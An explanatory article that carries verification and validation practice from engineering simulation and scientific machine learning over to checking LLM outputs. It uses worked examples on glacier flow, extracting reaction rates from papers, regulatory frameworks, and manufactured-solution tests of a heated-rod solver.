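# Verification and validation from scientific machine learning, applied to checking LLM outputs

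## What verification and validation are, and how they apply to LLM outputs

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that produces text or code in reply to a prompt. People ask LLMs for programs, simulation models, labels on ten thousand documents or the answer to one question. Much of the time they cannot check the reply directly, since someone who could check it easily would often not have needed to ask. They still want a reason to trust the reply beyond how plausible it looks.

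Engineers who simulate physical systems have faced this problem for decades. They can't burn down a high-rise to see how a fire spreads, or observe a glacier thirty years from now, so they have nothing to compare the simulation's result with. They usually test the model first on problems whose answers they already know. This practice is called verification and validation. Engineers distinguish strictly between the two terms, though most dictionaries treat them as synonyms.

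### One glacier, two kinds of error

Verifying a model means checking that it solves the stated equations or task correctly. Validating it means checking against independent observations that it is accurate enough for its intended use. Clementi and Barba (2020) give the engineers' short version in *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics*: "verification is solving the equations right, and validation is solving the right equations".

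A glacier shows the difference. Ice deforms under its own weight, and for a wide slab of ice on a slope a standard formula gives the speed of the surface:

u = ½ A τ³ H, with τ = ρ g H sin α

Here H is the thickness of the ice, α the slope, ρ the density, g the acceleration of gravity, τ the shear stress at the bed and A a constant for how soft the ice is. For ice 200 metres thick on a slope with sin α = 0.1, the stress is about 180,000 pascals. With a textbook value of A (2.4 × 10⁻²⁴ per cubic pascal per second), the surface moves 44 metres a year. A program for this formula passes a verification test if it prints 44 for these inputs.

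Now suppose surveyors plant stakes in the ice and find that it moves 90 metres a year. This glacier slides over its bed on a film of meltwater, and the formula has no term for sliding. Further verification would not reveal the problem, because the program correctly solves an equation that is wrong for this glacier.

The opposite case is worse. Suppose the programmer forgot the ½. The program then prints 88, which matches the stakes, so anyone who looked only at the measurements would accept a program with two faults that happen to cancel. On a neighbouring glacier of the same shape but frozen to its bed, the ice moves at 44 and the program still prints 88. *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006) accordingly lists "Verification must precede validation" first among the key principles it takes from the solid-mechanics guide of the American Society of Mechanical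 Engineers (ASME).

An estimate of 44 metres a year when the true speed is 90 may be good enough, depending on what engineers call the model's intended use: the question it is to answer, the conditions in which it will answer it, and the decision that depends on it. The estimate is good enough for a road builder who only needs to know whether the ice moves more than ten metres a year, but not for a water company that wants to know how much ice will break off into its reservoir in 2050. The yearly volume of that ice is the company's quantity of interest, the output on which its decision depends. The thinner, warmer glacier of 2050 belongs to the application domain, the range of conditions or questions in which the company will use the model, often without known answers.

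The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, quoting a 1998 aerospace guide, defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". The result is therefore a degree of accuracy for a purpose, and in practice it tends to be mixed. When Clementi and Barba compared their own program with measurements of light reflected from tiny silicon carbide pillars, the strongest resonance and two others matched, but several minor ones did not. Whether that is accurate enough depends on whether the intended use requires the minor resonances.

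Verification and validation both use known-answer tests, which are tests on questions whose right answers the tester already has. The set of right answers is called the answer key. The key usually comes from mathematics in verification (the 44) and from observation in validation (the 90). It is much less useful if whoever builds the model has seen it. Schwer reports the ASME committee's view that experimenters should keep their results from the modellers until the simulations are finished, because people who know the result tune the model towards it. With LLMs, this problem is called contamination, which means that test questions or their answers are in the model's training data or the model can access them during the test.

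### Calibration, training and cross-validation

Calibration means adjusting a model's inputs to fit measurements. (LLM researchers also use the word for something different, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.) A modeller who doesn't know that the glacier slides can raise A from 2.4 to 4.9 × 10⁻²⁴ so that the formula gives the measured 90 metres a year. Schwer calls the result a "calibrated rather than validated" model. Its predictions go wrong when conditions change. In the formula, speed is proportional to the fourth power of thickness, so if the ice thins by a tenth, the calibrated model predicts 59 metres a year. The real glacier would slow only to 75 metres a year if sliding still contributed 46.

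Training a machine-learning model also means fitting it to data, but the model has many more adjustable numbers, and they are harder to check afterwards. The glacier formula has one adjustable constant, and a glaciologist can compare its value, 4.9, with laboratory measurements of ice and see reason to doubt it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) includes a network design with two inputs and three layers of 141, 434 and 244 nodes. That network has about 169,000 adjustable numbers, and no laboratory measurement can show what any of them should be.

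An LLM's user normally does no training but does write the prompt. A user who rewords a prompt until the LLM gets fifty known questions right has calibrated the prompt to those questions, so they can no longer serve as a test.

Cross-validation causes more confusion because its name contains the word "validation". In five-fold cross-validation, a modeller splits the data into five parts, trains on four, scores the model on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. Wu and colleagues did this with neutron measurements from SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. The reactor's control rods can move through 600 millimetres, but the data came from past operating cycles that covered only about 100 of them, and unevenly. A good cross-validation score on such data supports predictions within those 100 millimetres but provides little evidence about the other 500.

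Cross-validation can also fail to test a model against reality. A network trained on ten thousand runs of the glacier program without sliding may get a nearly perfect cross-validation score and still miss the real speed by half, because it has learned to reproduce a program that is wrong about the glacier.

Machine-learning vocabulary adds to the confusion. Wu and colleagues point out that in machine learning, "validation data" are used to choose settings such as the number of layers, while the data an engineer would use for validation are called "testing data". Even testing data are suitable for validation in the engineer's sense only if they are independent observations from conditions like those of the intended use.

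### How the practice developed

Operations researchers, who modelled factories, markets and wars, argued about these ideas first. The first engineering standards document was the *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), which a committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) had worked on for six years. Committee members then encouraged their colleagues in solid mechanics to write a counterpart, and ASME chartered a committee to do so in 2001. According to Schwer, who chaired the ASME committee, it started from the "naive idea" that it could easily modify the aerospace text. The committee took five years to write the roughly thirty pages of ASME's *Guide for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2006). It deliberately called the document a "guide" because it thought a step-by-step standard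 was many years off.

Agreement on the terms did not lead to much compliance. Lee, Ghia and colleagues (2016) reported in *Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics*, a presentation for the aerospace committee, that eighteen years after the guide, very few analysts estimated the numerical error in their solutions and very few managers asked about it.

Scientific machine learning (SciML) uses machine learning to learn, improve or speed up the simulation of physical systems. For instance, a network can approximate the output of a slow program in a fraction of the time. The US Department of Energy held a workshop on SciML from 30 January to 1 February 2018. Steven Lee presented the workshop to the department's advisory committee that April in *Scientific Machine Learning Basic Research Needs (BRN) Workshop* (2018), and the final report followed in February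 2019. ASME also set up a subcommittee on verification and validation for machine-learning models.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, a 2025 preprint by Jakeman, Barba, Martins and O'Leary-Roseberry, combines the two lines of work. GW Engineering's *New Research Outlines Recommendations for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) announced the journal version in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*. The four researchers think that good modelling practice in SciML has lagged behind its use, and they offer their proposals to start a discussion about a consensus. The proposals have four components: problem definition, verification, validation, and a continuing effort to build credibility. The 16 recommendations include stating what the model must predict and how accurately, testing the code and the trained model, comparing predictions with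 observations, and documenting data and training well enough for others to repeat the work.

### Why learned models are harder to verify

A numerical method for solving an equation usually comes with a theorem about how its error shrinks as the grid gets finer. The error shrinks as a power of the grid spacing, and the exponent is called the order of accuracy. Each time an engineer halves the grid spacing of a second-order method, the error should fall to a quarter, for example from 8% to 2% and then to 0.5%. If the errors go 8%, 4%, 2% instead, the program almost certainly contains a mistake, even though every answer may look reasonable.

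Engineers need a problem with an exact answer to measure such errors. If none exists, they can choose a solution first and then construct a problem that it solves exactly (a manufactured solution). They can also substitute a computed solution back into its equation and look at the residual, which is the amount by which the solution fails to satisfy the equation. "Residual" also refers to the difference between the data and a model's output.

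Few of these methods are available for a trained network. Doubling the training data may halve the error or barely change it, and for most networks no theory gives the rate at which the error should fall if the program is correct. A tester who sees slow improvement therefore cannot tell whether the cause is a programming mistake or a hard problem. Kopanicakova (2026), in *Towards trustworthy use of scientific machine-learning in large scale numerical simulations*, lists the lack of explicit error control among the field's main weaknesses.

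Training is also random. It starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and as Wu and colleagues explain, two runs can reach different solutions. A verification test therefore applies only to the trained copy it was run on and has to be repeated after retraining.

A learned model infers from data what an equation-based model takes from physics. A tester can check whether the glacier program solves its formula, but a network trained on stake measurements has no formula to solve, so the tester has to ask a vaguer question, such as whether the training procedure recovers a known relationship when the data contain one. Noise, gaps in the data, an unsuitable network and an unlucky training run all contribute to the same final error, and Wu and colleagues write that modellers can usually only measure their combined effect.

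### The step to LLMs

Jakeman and his co-authors write about predictive models of physical systems, not LLMs. Their recommendations therefore can't be cited as advice about LLMs, and applying them to LLM outputs requires a separate argument.

Verification and validation can be applied to LLMs because a known-answer test needs only a question, a reply and an answer key. The system being tested doesn't have to contain an equation, which is why engineers could extend the practice to neural networks. Lee and colleagues describe verification and validation as resting on a "philosophy of skepticism" whose basic procedure is testing, and that attitude suits an LLM at least as well as a flow solver. The habits of stating the intended use beforehand, keeping the answer key hidden and reporting a measured error instead of an impression also transfer easily.

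Methods for extrapolating beyond tested conditions transfer less well to LLMs. Even for flow simulations, the NPARC Alliance acknowledges that verification and validation cannot formally estimate accuracy outside the tested conditions. Engineers can only cite the verification results and the most similar validated case. For large extrapolations, Lee and colleagues want engineers to reason from physics rather than statistics. A glaciologist can do that because ice conserves mass at 300 metres of thickness just as it does at 200, but no comparable theory predicts how an LLM will respond to a new kind of question. An LLM also accepts any question, so its application domain has no natural boundary. Its users seldom know what was in the training text, and the provider can change the model without changing its name. Even in physics, philosophers dispute how far success on known questions carries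 over to unknown ones, and the dispute matters more for LLMs.

Part of the difficulty goes away, however, once one notices that an LLM's user can test two different things.

### Testing the LLM and testing what it delivers

Suppose a glaciologist asks an LLM to write a program that calculates a glacier's surface speed. She can test the LLM by giving it 200 programming tasks with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Or she can test the program by running it for ice 200 metres thick with a slope of 0.1 and checking that it returns 44 metres per year.

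If the LLM gets 180 of the 200 right, she can expect about nine in ten of its programs for similar tasks to work, but she still doesn't know whether this one does. Running the program gives her evidence about that program, and the result doesn't depend on whether an LLM, a student or a professor wrote it. The result also remains valid until someone edits the program, even if the provider withdraws the LLM. She can use all the older methods to check the program, including those that rely on physics.

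How much she can do in this way depends on what the LLM has delivered.

| What the LLM delivers | Checks on the thing itself | What the LLM's record adds |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Runs on problems with exact answers | How often to expect faults, and so how hard to look |
| A simulation model | The same runs, then comparison with measurements | Little about whether the equations suit this system |
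| A formal proof | A proof-checking program goes through every step | Nothing about its validity, once the checker accepts it |
| A large batch of labels | An expert labels a random sample and compares | The error rate on earlier, similar batches |
| A single answer | Substitution into an equation or comparison with related facts, where possible | Often the main evidence |

A formal proof is one extreme, because it can be checked regardless of how often the LLM fails. If an LLM gets 99 proofs out of 100 wrong and the checker accepts the hundredth, that proof is still sound. The checker cannot determine whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person has to read it, and that reading is the closest thing a proof has to validation. A single factual answer is the other extreme, because there may be no check to run, leaving the user to rely on the LLM's record with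 similar questions. Labels fall between the two, because the expert's sample comes from the same batch the user received and so tests both the LLM and that batch.

An LLM's good track record is still some evidence that its program is correct after the program passes a test, because tests miss some faults. Suppose a test catches 80% of faulty programs and passes every correct one. If an LLM gets 90 programs in 100 right, the test passes those 90 and 2 faulty ones, so about 2% of the programs that pass are faulty. If another LLM gets only 50 in 100 right, the same test passes those 50 and 10 faulty ones, so one in six of the programs that pass is faulty.

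That calculation assumes that the LLM is no more likely to make the faults the test misses than to make other faults. The assumption easily fails when the glaciologist lets the LLM write the test too. An LLM that left the ½ out of the program may also leave it out of the expected value, in which case the test compares 88 with 88 and passes.

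## Stating the intended use, the required accuracy and the evidence needed

A test that compares 88 with 88 passes because nobody decided beforehand where the expected value should come from. Before running a test, engineers try to write down the intended use, the quantity of interest, the largest error the decision can tolerate, and the evidence that would show the error is smaller than that. They need to set the acceptance threshold first because a team that has already seen a score of 94% can easily find reasons why it is enough, and would have done the same with 91%.

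Jakeman and colleagues use ice sheets to show how much a model's purpose affects what it must predict accurately. A researcher who wants to explain how a glacier behaves needs its thickness and speed everywhere. Someone assessing the risk from rising seas needs only the loss of ice, but under many emissions scenarios. In engineering design, a model has to be accurate only for the designs tried during the search for the best one.

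### The four domains

Their running example is Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Nobody knows the friction between the ice and the ground, so modellers infer it from recent measurements of how fast the surface moves. A neural network can speed up this work by learning from a conventional simulation how thickness and friction determine speed. Jakeman and colleagues want modellers to specify four domains, each with its own conditions and usually its own quantity to predict:

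- **Verification:** simple problems with known solutions, on which the modeller checks the entire state of the ice sheet.
- **Calibration:** the glacier's present surface speed, to which the modeller fits the friction.
- **Validation:** how fast the grounding line, where the ice lifts off its bed and begins to float, moved over the last decade.
- **Application:** the change in the glacier's mass by 2100.

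The processes become more complicated and the data scarcer from the first domain to the last. Modellers can invent as many simple problems as they need. Surface speeds have to be measured with instruments, but many measurements exist. The grounding-line data are one short record from one glacier. There are no data for 2100, which is why a model is needed.

The quantity of interest also changes, from surface speed to change in mass. A network that reproduces surface speeds to within 1% has not yet been shown to predict changes in mass, and it may do badly once the ocean is warmer than in its training data. Writing down the domains doesn't make its predictions more reliable, but it can improve the choice of validation data. If the application lies in a warmer climate, a modeller can keep the warmest years on record for validation instead of a random selection.

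### A worked case: reaction rates from published papers

Suppose a company has a thousand candidate refrigerants and, for each, a paper reporting how fast the compound reacts with hydroxyl radicals (OH), which remove many such gases from the air. A compound's lifetime in the air is roughly

lifetime = 1 / (k × [OH])

where k is the measured rate constant and [OH] is about a million radicals per cubic centimetre. If k is 10⁻¹⁴ cubic centimetres per molecule per second, the lifetime is 10⁸ seconds, or 3.2 years. The company wants to keep only compounds that last less than two years, and it asks an LLM to find k in each paper. If the LLM returns 10⁻¹³ instead of 10⁻¹⁴, the lifetime shrinks to four months and the compound goes through.

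The company can work out the tolerable error from the decision. Its chemists plan to recheck by hand every compound whose computed lifetime is within 15% of the two-year limit. An error of up to 10% in k changes the lifetime by at most 11%, so the chemists will recheck any compound that such an error puts on the wrong side of the limit. A value with a larger error counts as wrong. Each compound the company wrongly keeps leads to a wasted laboratory measurement, which costs, say, 4,000 dollars, and the company is willing to waste 40,000. In the worst case every wrong value leads to one wasted measurement, so the company can accept ten wrong values in a thousand, or 1%.

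An LLM that outputs "not reported" for every paper would meet that threshold because it never returns a wrong value, so the company also needs a limit on missed values.

| Item | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Dropping refrigerants that stay in the air for more than two years |
| Quantity of interest | The rate constant at room temperature that the researchers measured themselves, not one they cite or calculate |
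| Tolerable error | At most 1% of papers with a value off by more than 10%; at most 5% with a missed value |
| Verification domain | Short passages that the chemists write around rates of their own choosing, in various units and layouts |
| Calibration domain | 50 real papers on which the chemists improve the prompt |
| Validation domain | A random sample of the other 950, which two chemists read without seeing the LLM's values |
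| Application domain | The papers nobody has read, including blurred scans from the 1970s |
| Cost of a mistake | 4,000 dollars for a compound wrongly kept; perhaps a product for one wrongly dropped |

Answers are scarce here too, but chemists can get more by reading the rate constants in published papers, whereas nobody can yet measure the glacier in 2100. The company should therefore validate on a random sample of the papers it cares about, because this is the best evidence available. How many papers the chemists must read depends on how small an error rate they want to demonstrate. If they pick the papers that are easiest to open, they will get recent, clean files and won't test the scans with barely legible exponents.

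### Letting the risk set the amount of evidence

A company that drops compounds without checking the papers needs much more evidence that the LLM is accurate than a chemist who rereads each paper before using the number. ASME turned this intuition into a procedure for physics-based models in V&V 40, its 2018 standard for medical devices. ASME (2026) added a worked example, a simulation that identifies which size of a knee implant part is the worst case for fatigue testing.

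The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed the standard's main concepts for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model is to help answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and what other evidence will bear on the question.
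3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

Model risk combines two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA illustrates these factors with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI model uses images to check that each vial contains the right volume of an injectable drug. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could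 lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium.

The vial example shows that a user can reduce model risk without improving the model. The refrigerant company could do the same. Chemists can often estimate k from a compound's structure to within a factor of a few. If they open the paper whenever their estimate and the LLM's value differ by more than a factor of five, they will catch most mistakes in units and exponents and reduce the LLM's influence. Asking a second LLM to read the same paper would help less, since it may misread the same blurred exponent.

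The FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria and more detailed documentation where the risk is higher, but it gives no numbers and acknowledges that assessing risk takes judgement. It is more definite about testing, saying that test data should be independent of development data, every performance figure should have a confidence interval, and where a person works with the model, the evaluation should cover the two together. The last point matters a great deal for LLMs, because human review lowers the risk only if the reviewer catches the errors.

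If the model is not credible enough, FDA lists five options: bring in other evidence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the use. The list does not include lowering the threshold until the model passes.

The guidance is not in force. FDA's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still listed it as a draft at the end of June 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority.

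FDA's device centre addressed LLMs more directly in August 2026 with a non-binding discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the centre thinks it is impractical to test every input such a device might receive. It is considering an approach modelled on how clinicians qualify, in which a device would first be benchmarked on knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirmed under clinical or similar conditions. Its risk scheme again has two axes, the consequence of relying on a wrong output and how far the device acts by itself, from giving information to taking action.

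### Grading the evidence

Risk determines how much evidence a user needs, but the user also has to judge how much evidence there is. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano proposed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model for this purpose in 2007. It grades the evidence behind a simulation, not the simulation's accuracy, by assigning a level from 0 to 3 to each of six elements: how faithfully the model represents the object's geometry, the physics it includes, code verification, solution verification (estimating the numerical error in a particular result), validation, and the treatment of uncertainty.

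Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the levels along with what they require for uncertainty:

| Level | Decision and role of the simulation | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low consequence, minimal role, as in a scoping study | Judgement only |
| 1 | Moderate consequence, some role, as in design support | Analysts carry uncertainties through to the result, with many strong assumptions |
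| 2 | High consequence, large role, as in support for qualifying a product | Analysts separate random variation from lack of knowledge; some peer review |
| 3 | High consequence, decision based on the simulation, as in certification | Comprehensive analysis without significant assumptions; independent peer review |

The middle column contains the same two factors as FDA's model risk. An organisation first determines the level the decision requires, then looks for elements that fall short of it. A high level on one element doesn't make up for a low level on another. As Acquesta points out, a careful analysis of uncertainty won't reveal a bug in the code or show that the model answers the wrong question.

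For this reason a single overall score is a poor summary. *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series via Automatic Visualization* (Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai, 2026) notes that NASA's credibility scale for simulations does not compute one. The paper's own system nevertheless has an LLM score several indicators and combines them into one weighted average. With six equally weighted elements, a simulation that scores 1 on five and 0 on validation would average 0.83, a high score for a model that nobody has compared with reality.

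Sandia has adapted the six elements to machine learning, and Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* phrases each as a question. An element on data replaces the one on geometry, and its question is whether the data represent the population of interest. The other five questions are whether the model preserves the physics it should, whether the code is sound, whether users of the results can get an explanation of them, whether predictions agree with data kept out of training, and which uncertainties remain.

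Most of these questions make sense for the refrigerant papers. The test sample should include old scans. Physics can be used to check the values, because molecules collide only so often. This means k for a reaction with OH can't be much above 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a returned value of 10⁻⁸ must be wrong. The code includes any program that converts the units. For an explanation, the company can require the LLM to quote the sentence containing the number, so that a chemist can find it in the paper.

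Explanation is the weakest of the replacements because no explanation, however convincing, estimates the numerical error as solution verification does. Acquesta says evaluating code and solutions is among the hardest elements to define for machine learning, and also wants the maturity of explanation methods assessed.

### Nuclear power and ASME's unfinished standard

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from Idaho National Laboratory specifically for LLMs. It divides an LLM's life into four phases: data, development, deployment and monitoring. Each phase includes verification, validation and benchmarking (comparison with other models or earlier versions). Each of these has an automated and a human form, so there are 24 kinds of check. "Validation" is broader here than in engineering simulation and includes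 whether the finished system works for its users on their actual tasks.

Few applications need all 24. Boring and colleagues recommend a graded approach in which a narrow application with no bearing on safety needs only a few. However, they insist on human experts when no objective measure of correctness exists, when errors in the output could have serious consequences, when someone wants to reuse a model in a new context, and when the model may give a plausible answer to something it doesn't know. In one project, the laboratory is digitising the records of 52 historic research reactors. The records predate any standard classification, so experts have to sort them before automated checks can begin. In another, which tested small language models on nuclear documents, good automated scores did not always correspond to usefulness to people. Boring and colleagues mention that result only briefly,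 without figures. Their framework specifies which kind of check is due and when, but leaves the choice of test and the passing mark to the developer.

*Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, a conference abstract by Joshua Kaizer, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposes a different kind of framework. Kaizer objects that most existing frameworks grew out of experience and expert judgement, and so may overlook errors not seen before. He starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and assesses whether each can reasonably be shown to hold. He treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which the modeller knows more than the data reveal. The framework covers only machine-learning models that predict physical values, so it offers little for LLM output in general. It is a staff member's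 proposal, not a commission rule.

Kaizer chairs the ASME subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, which has recently made a credibility framework its priority. ASME does not appear to have published a standard from it yet. In the car industry, SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) is an information report without mandatory requirements. For now, people checking LLM outputs have no standard to comply with, though they can borrow from existing frameworks.

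### What to record, and when to test again

A test result is worth little to someone who can't tell what produced it. The refrigerant company should keep:

- the threshold and the date on which it was set
- the exact model version, the settings and the full prompt
- the tools and files the LLM could use, including the program that turns the papers into text
- how the chemists drew the test papers, who made the answer key, and whether they had seen the LLM's values
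- every reply, including the wrong ones, and every departure from the plan

These records also show when to repeat the tests. For AI in drug manufacturing, the FDA recommends deciding in advance what to monitor, how often, and what triggers a retest. It recommends basing the amount of effort on the risk and on how much a change affects performance. Boring and colleagues consider a limited set of checks sufficient for a minor update to a well-tested LLM.

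Testing a new model version takes little work because the answer key already exists. The company should compare the replies paper by paper, not only the totals. Two versions can each get 295 of 300 papers right but fail on different ones, and the new failures may be among the compounds that matter.

Changing the prompt also requires rerunning the validation. If the chemists reworded the prompt because of mistakes they saw in the validation papers, those papers now count as calibration data, so the rerun needs new ones.

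Changes to tools are easy to overlook. If the company installs a new program for converting papers to text and it drops superscripts, 10⁻¹⁴ reaches the LLM as "10-14". The old test result then no longer applies, even though the model and the prompt haven't changed. Access to web search can instead raise the score through contamination.

Changing the type of question requires the most work. If the company moves on to reactions in water, the papers use different units and different errors are acceptable for the decision, so the company needs a new threshold and a new answer key. Such changes often happen gradually, as colleagues send the LLM papers that are a little less like the original ones each month.

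Performance can also change even if the company changes nothing, because the provider may alter the model without renaming it. FDA's device centre lists changes to the underlying model, the prompts and the guardrails among the ways a generative device evolves. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the centre is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including periodic repeats of the benchmark. The company can monitor performance on a small scale by running the same few dozen papers every month and investigating any value that changes.

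## Verifying a solver against exact solutions

The refrigerant company's chemists knew the right answers for their verification passages because they had written the passages around rates they chose. Engineers can test a differential equation solver the same way, by choosing a solution, called a manufactured solution, and working out the equation it satisfies. They usually run the solver on several grids and check how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, because a small error on one grid can be luck.

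### The method on a heated rod

Consider a rod of length 1 with a heater along it and ice at both ends, which keeps them at temperature zero. If u(x) is the steady temperature at position x and f(x) is the heating, then in suitable units

−u″ = f, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

where u″ is the second derivative of u. A program can store the temperature only at a limited number of points. It places them a distance h apart and replaces the second derivative with a central difference, which uses each point's two neighbours:

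(2u − u_left − u_right) / h² = f

With h = 1/10 there are nine points between the ends, so the program solves nine of these equations together. A tester would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a solution. The function u = sin(πx) works because it is zero at both ends.
2. Put it into the equation. Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx).
3. Compute the source term, f = π² sin(πx). This is the heating that would produce exactly the chosen temperature.
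4. Run the program with this f on grids with h = 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40.
5. Find the largest difference between the computed and the exact temperature on each grid. A correct program gives about 0.00827, 0.00206 and 0.00051.
6. Calculate the observed order of accuracy and compare it with the theoretical one.

The observed order is

p = log(E₁/E₂) / log(r)

where E₁ is the error on the coarser grid, E₂ the error on the finer one, and r the ratio of the two spacings, here 2. The first two grids give log(0.00827/0.00206) / log(2), or about 2.0, and the last two give the same. The theoretical order is also 2, because a Taylor expansion shows that the central difference misses −u″ by about h²/12 times the fourth derivative. Halving h should therefore divide the error by four, and it does.

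You can check the errors for this solution with a pocket calculator. The central difference multiplies sin(πx) by (4/h²) sin²(πh/2), while the exact factor is π². At h = 1/10 the computed factor is 9.789 instead of 9.870, so every computed temperature is 0.827% too high.

The same steps work for much harder equations. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, applied them to two programs for frictionless gas flow, on five grids from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both programs should have been second-order. The observed order of one approached 2 as the grid became finer. The order of the other seemed to level off slightly above 2, and Roy thought still finer grids would probably resolve the question.

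### Why one grid is not enough

Suppose a coding mistake multiplies the difference formula by 1.01, so the program solves −1.01 u″ = f. Its largest errors on the three grids are 0.0017, 0.0079 and 0.0094.

On the coarsest grid, the faulty program is nearly five times as accurate as the correct one, so a tester who ran only that grid would prefer the faulty program. The coarse grid makes the temperatures 0.83% too high and the bug makes them 1% too low, so the two errors almost cancel. Refining the grid removes its error but not the bug's, so the total error grows towards 0.0099.

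Other bugs let the error shrink, but too slowly. If the program reads each value of f one grid point too far to the right, the computed temperatures still approach the exact ones:

| Grid spacing | Correct program | Formula multiplied by 1.01 | f read one point off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.00827 | 0.0017 | 0.092 |
| 1/20 | 0.00206 | 0.0079 | 0.040 |
| 1/40 | 0.00051 | 0.0094 | 0.018 |
| Observed order, last two grids | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

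Roy ranks the possible tests by rigour. The weakest is an expert's opinion that the output looks right, and here all three programs draw a similar arch. Measuring the error on one grid is slightly better, followed by checking whether the error shrinks as the grid is refined, and then whether it shrinks at the expected rate. The program that reads f one point off passes every test except the one for the expected rate. Roy recommends that test for acceptance because it is the hardest to satisfy and so the most sensitive to mistakes.

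Salari and Knupp (2000) claim in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They support this with blind tests, which also show the kinds of mistake it cannot expose. For example, it won't normally find a mistake that only makes a program slow or prone to crashing, because such a mistake doesn't change the answers.

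Experienced groups make such mistakes too. Galbraith and Olliver Gooch (2016) summarised the verification cases at a workshop on high-order methods for fluid dynamics, where three groups withdrew their results after concluding that their codes had bugs. The most common mistakes were using a viscosity that varies with temperature where the problem called for a constant one, and giving reference quantities with too few digits.

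### Choosing a solution that can expose mistakes

The function sin(πx) is easy to work with, but it is not a very good choice because it is symmetric about the middle of the rod, so a program that reads f backwards would pass. It is also zero at both ends, so a program that ignores the boundary temperatures would also pass. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, found essentially the second mistake in a solver written by an LLM. A tester can catch both mistakes by adding a test with u = eˣ, which has the source term f = −eˣ and end temperatures of 1 and 2.718.

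The chosen temperature can be one that no heater would produce, because verification is only about the mathematics. Roy still advises choosing smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, making sure none of their derivatives vanish, and keeping the terms of the equation similar in size. If the program takes the square root of a temperature, the chosen temperature has to be positive.

These rules explain why textbook solutions often make poor tests. One of the few exact solutions for a viscous fluid describes the flow between two plates, one of which slides. The speed increases linearly from one plate to the other, so its second derivative and the viscous term containing it are both zero. A program could have the wrong factor in that term and still reproduce the flow perfectly.

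The method requires a program that accepts an arbitrary source term, which often means changing the code, and each additional physical option needs a new source term. For complicated equations, Roy recommends deriving the source terms with symbolic algebra software. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, notes in the description of its book on the subject that someone without access to the source code can still measure the order of accuracy, but needs a problem that already has an exact solution.

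A correct program can fail this test. If the tester drops the minus sign in step 3, the program returns −sin(πx), and the error stays near 2 on every grid. The grids may also be too coarse for the theoretical rate to appear. Many programs solve their equations by repeated approximation and stop early, which leaves an error that refining the grid doesn't remove. Roy wants this leftover error and the rounding error to be at least 100 times smaller than the error under test. For the rod at h = 1/40, that means below 0.000005.

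Very accurate methods run into the limits of computer arithmetic. *OpenSBLI* (2016) describes a framework that automatically generates flow solvers, with schemes of up to twelfth order. Its convergence plot for the twelfth-order scheme departs from the expected line, probably because the error had reached the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

### Estimating the error when there is no exact answer

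So far the tester has been checking the program, which engineers call code verification. Solution verification checks the result the user needs, for which nobody has an exact answer. According to Roy, code verification is needed roughly once for a given set of program options, but solution verification has to be repeated for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones.

The usual tool is Richardson extrapolation. If a second-order program has an error of C h² on a fine grid, its error on a grid twice as coarse is 4C h². The difference between the two results is then 3C h², three times the error of the fine one. This gives

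exact value ≈ fine + (fine − coarse) / 3

Suppose the user of the rod program doesn't know the solution and wants the temperature at the midpoint. The program gives 1.008265 for h = 1/10 and 1.002059 for h = 1/20. The formula gives 1.002059 − 0.002069 = 0.99999. The true value is 1, so this estimate is about 200 times as accurate as the h = 1/20 result. Richardson used the technique to find the stresses in a masonry dam from two solutions he had calculated by hand.

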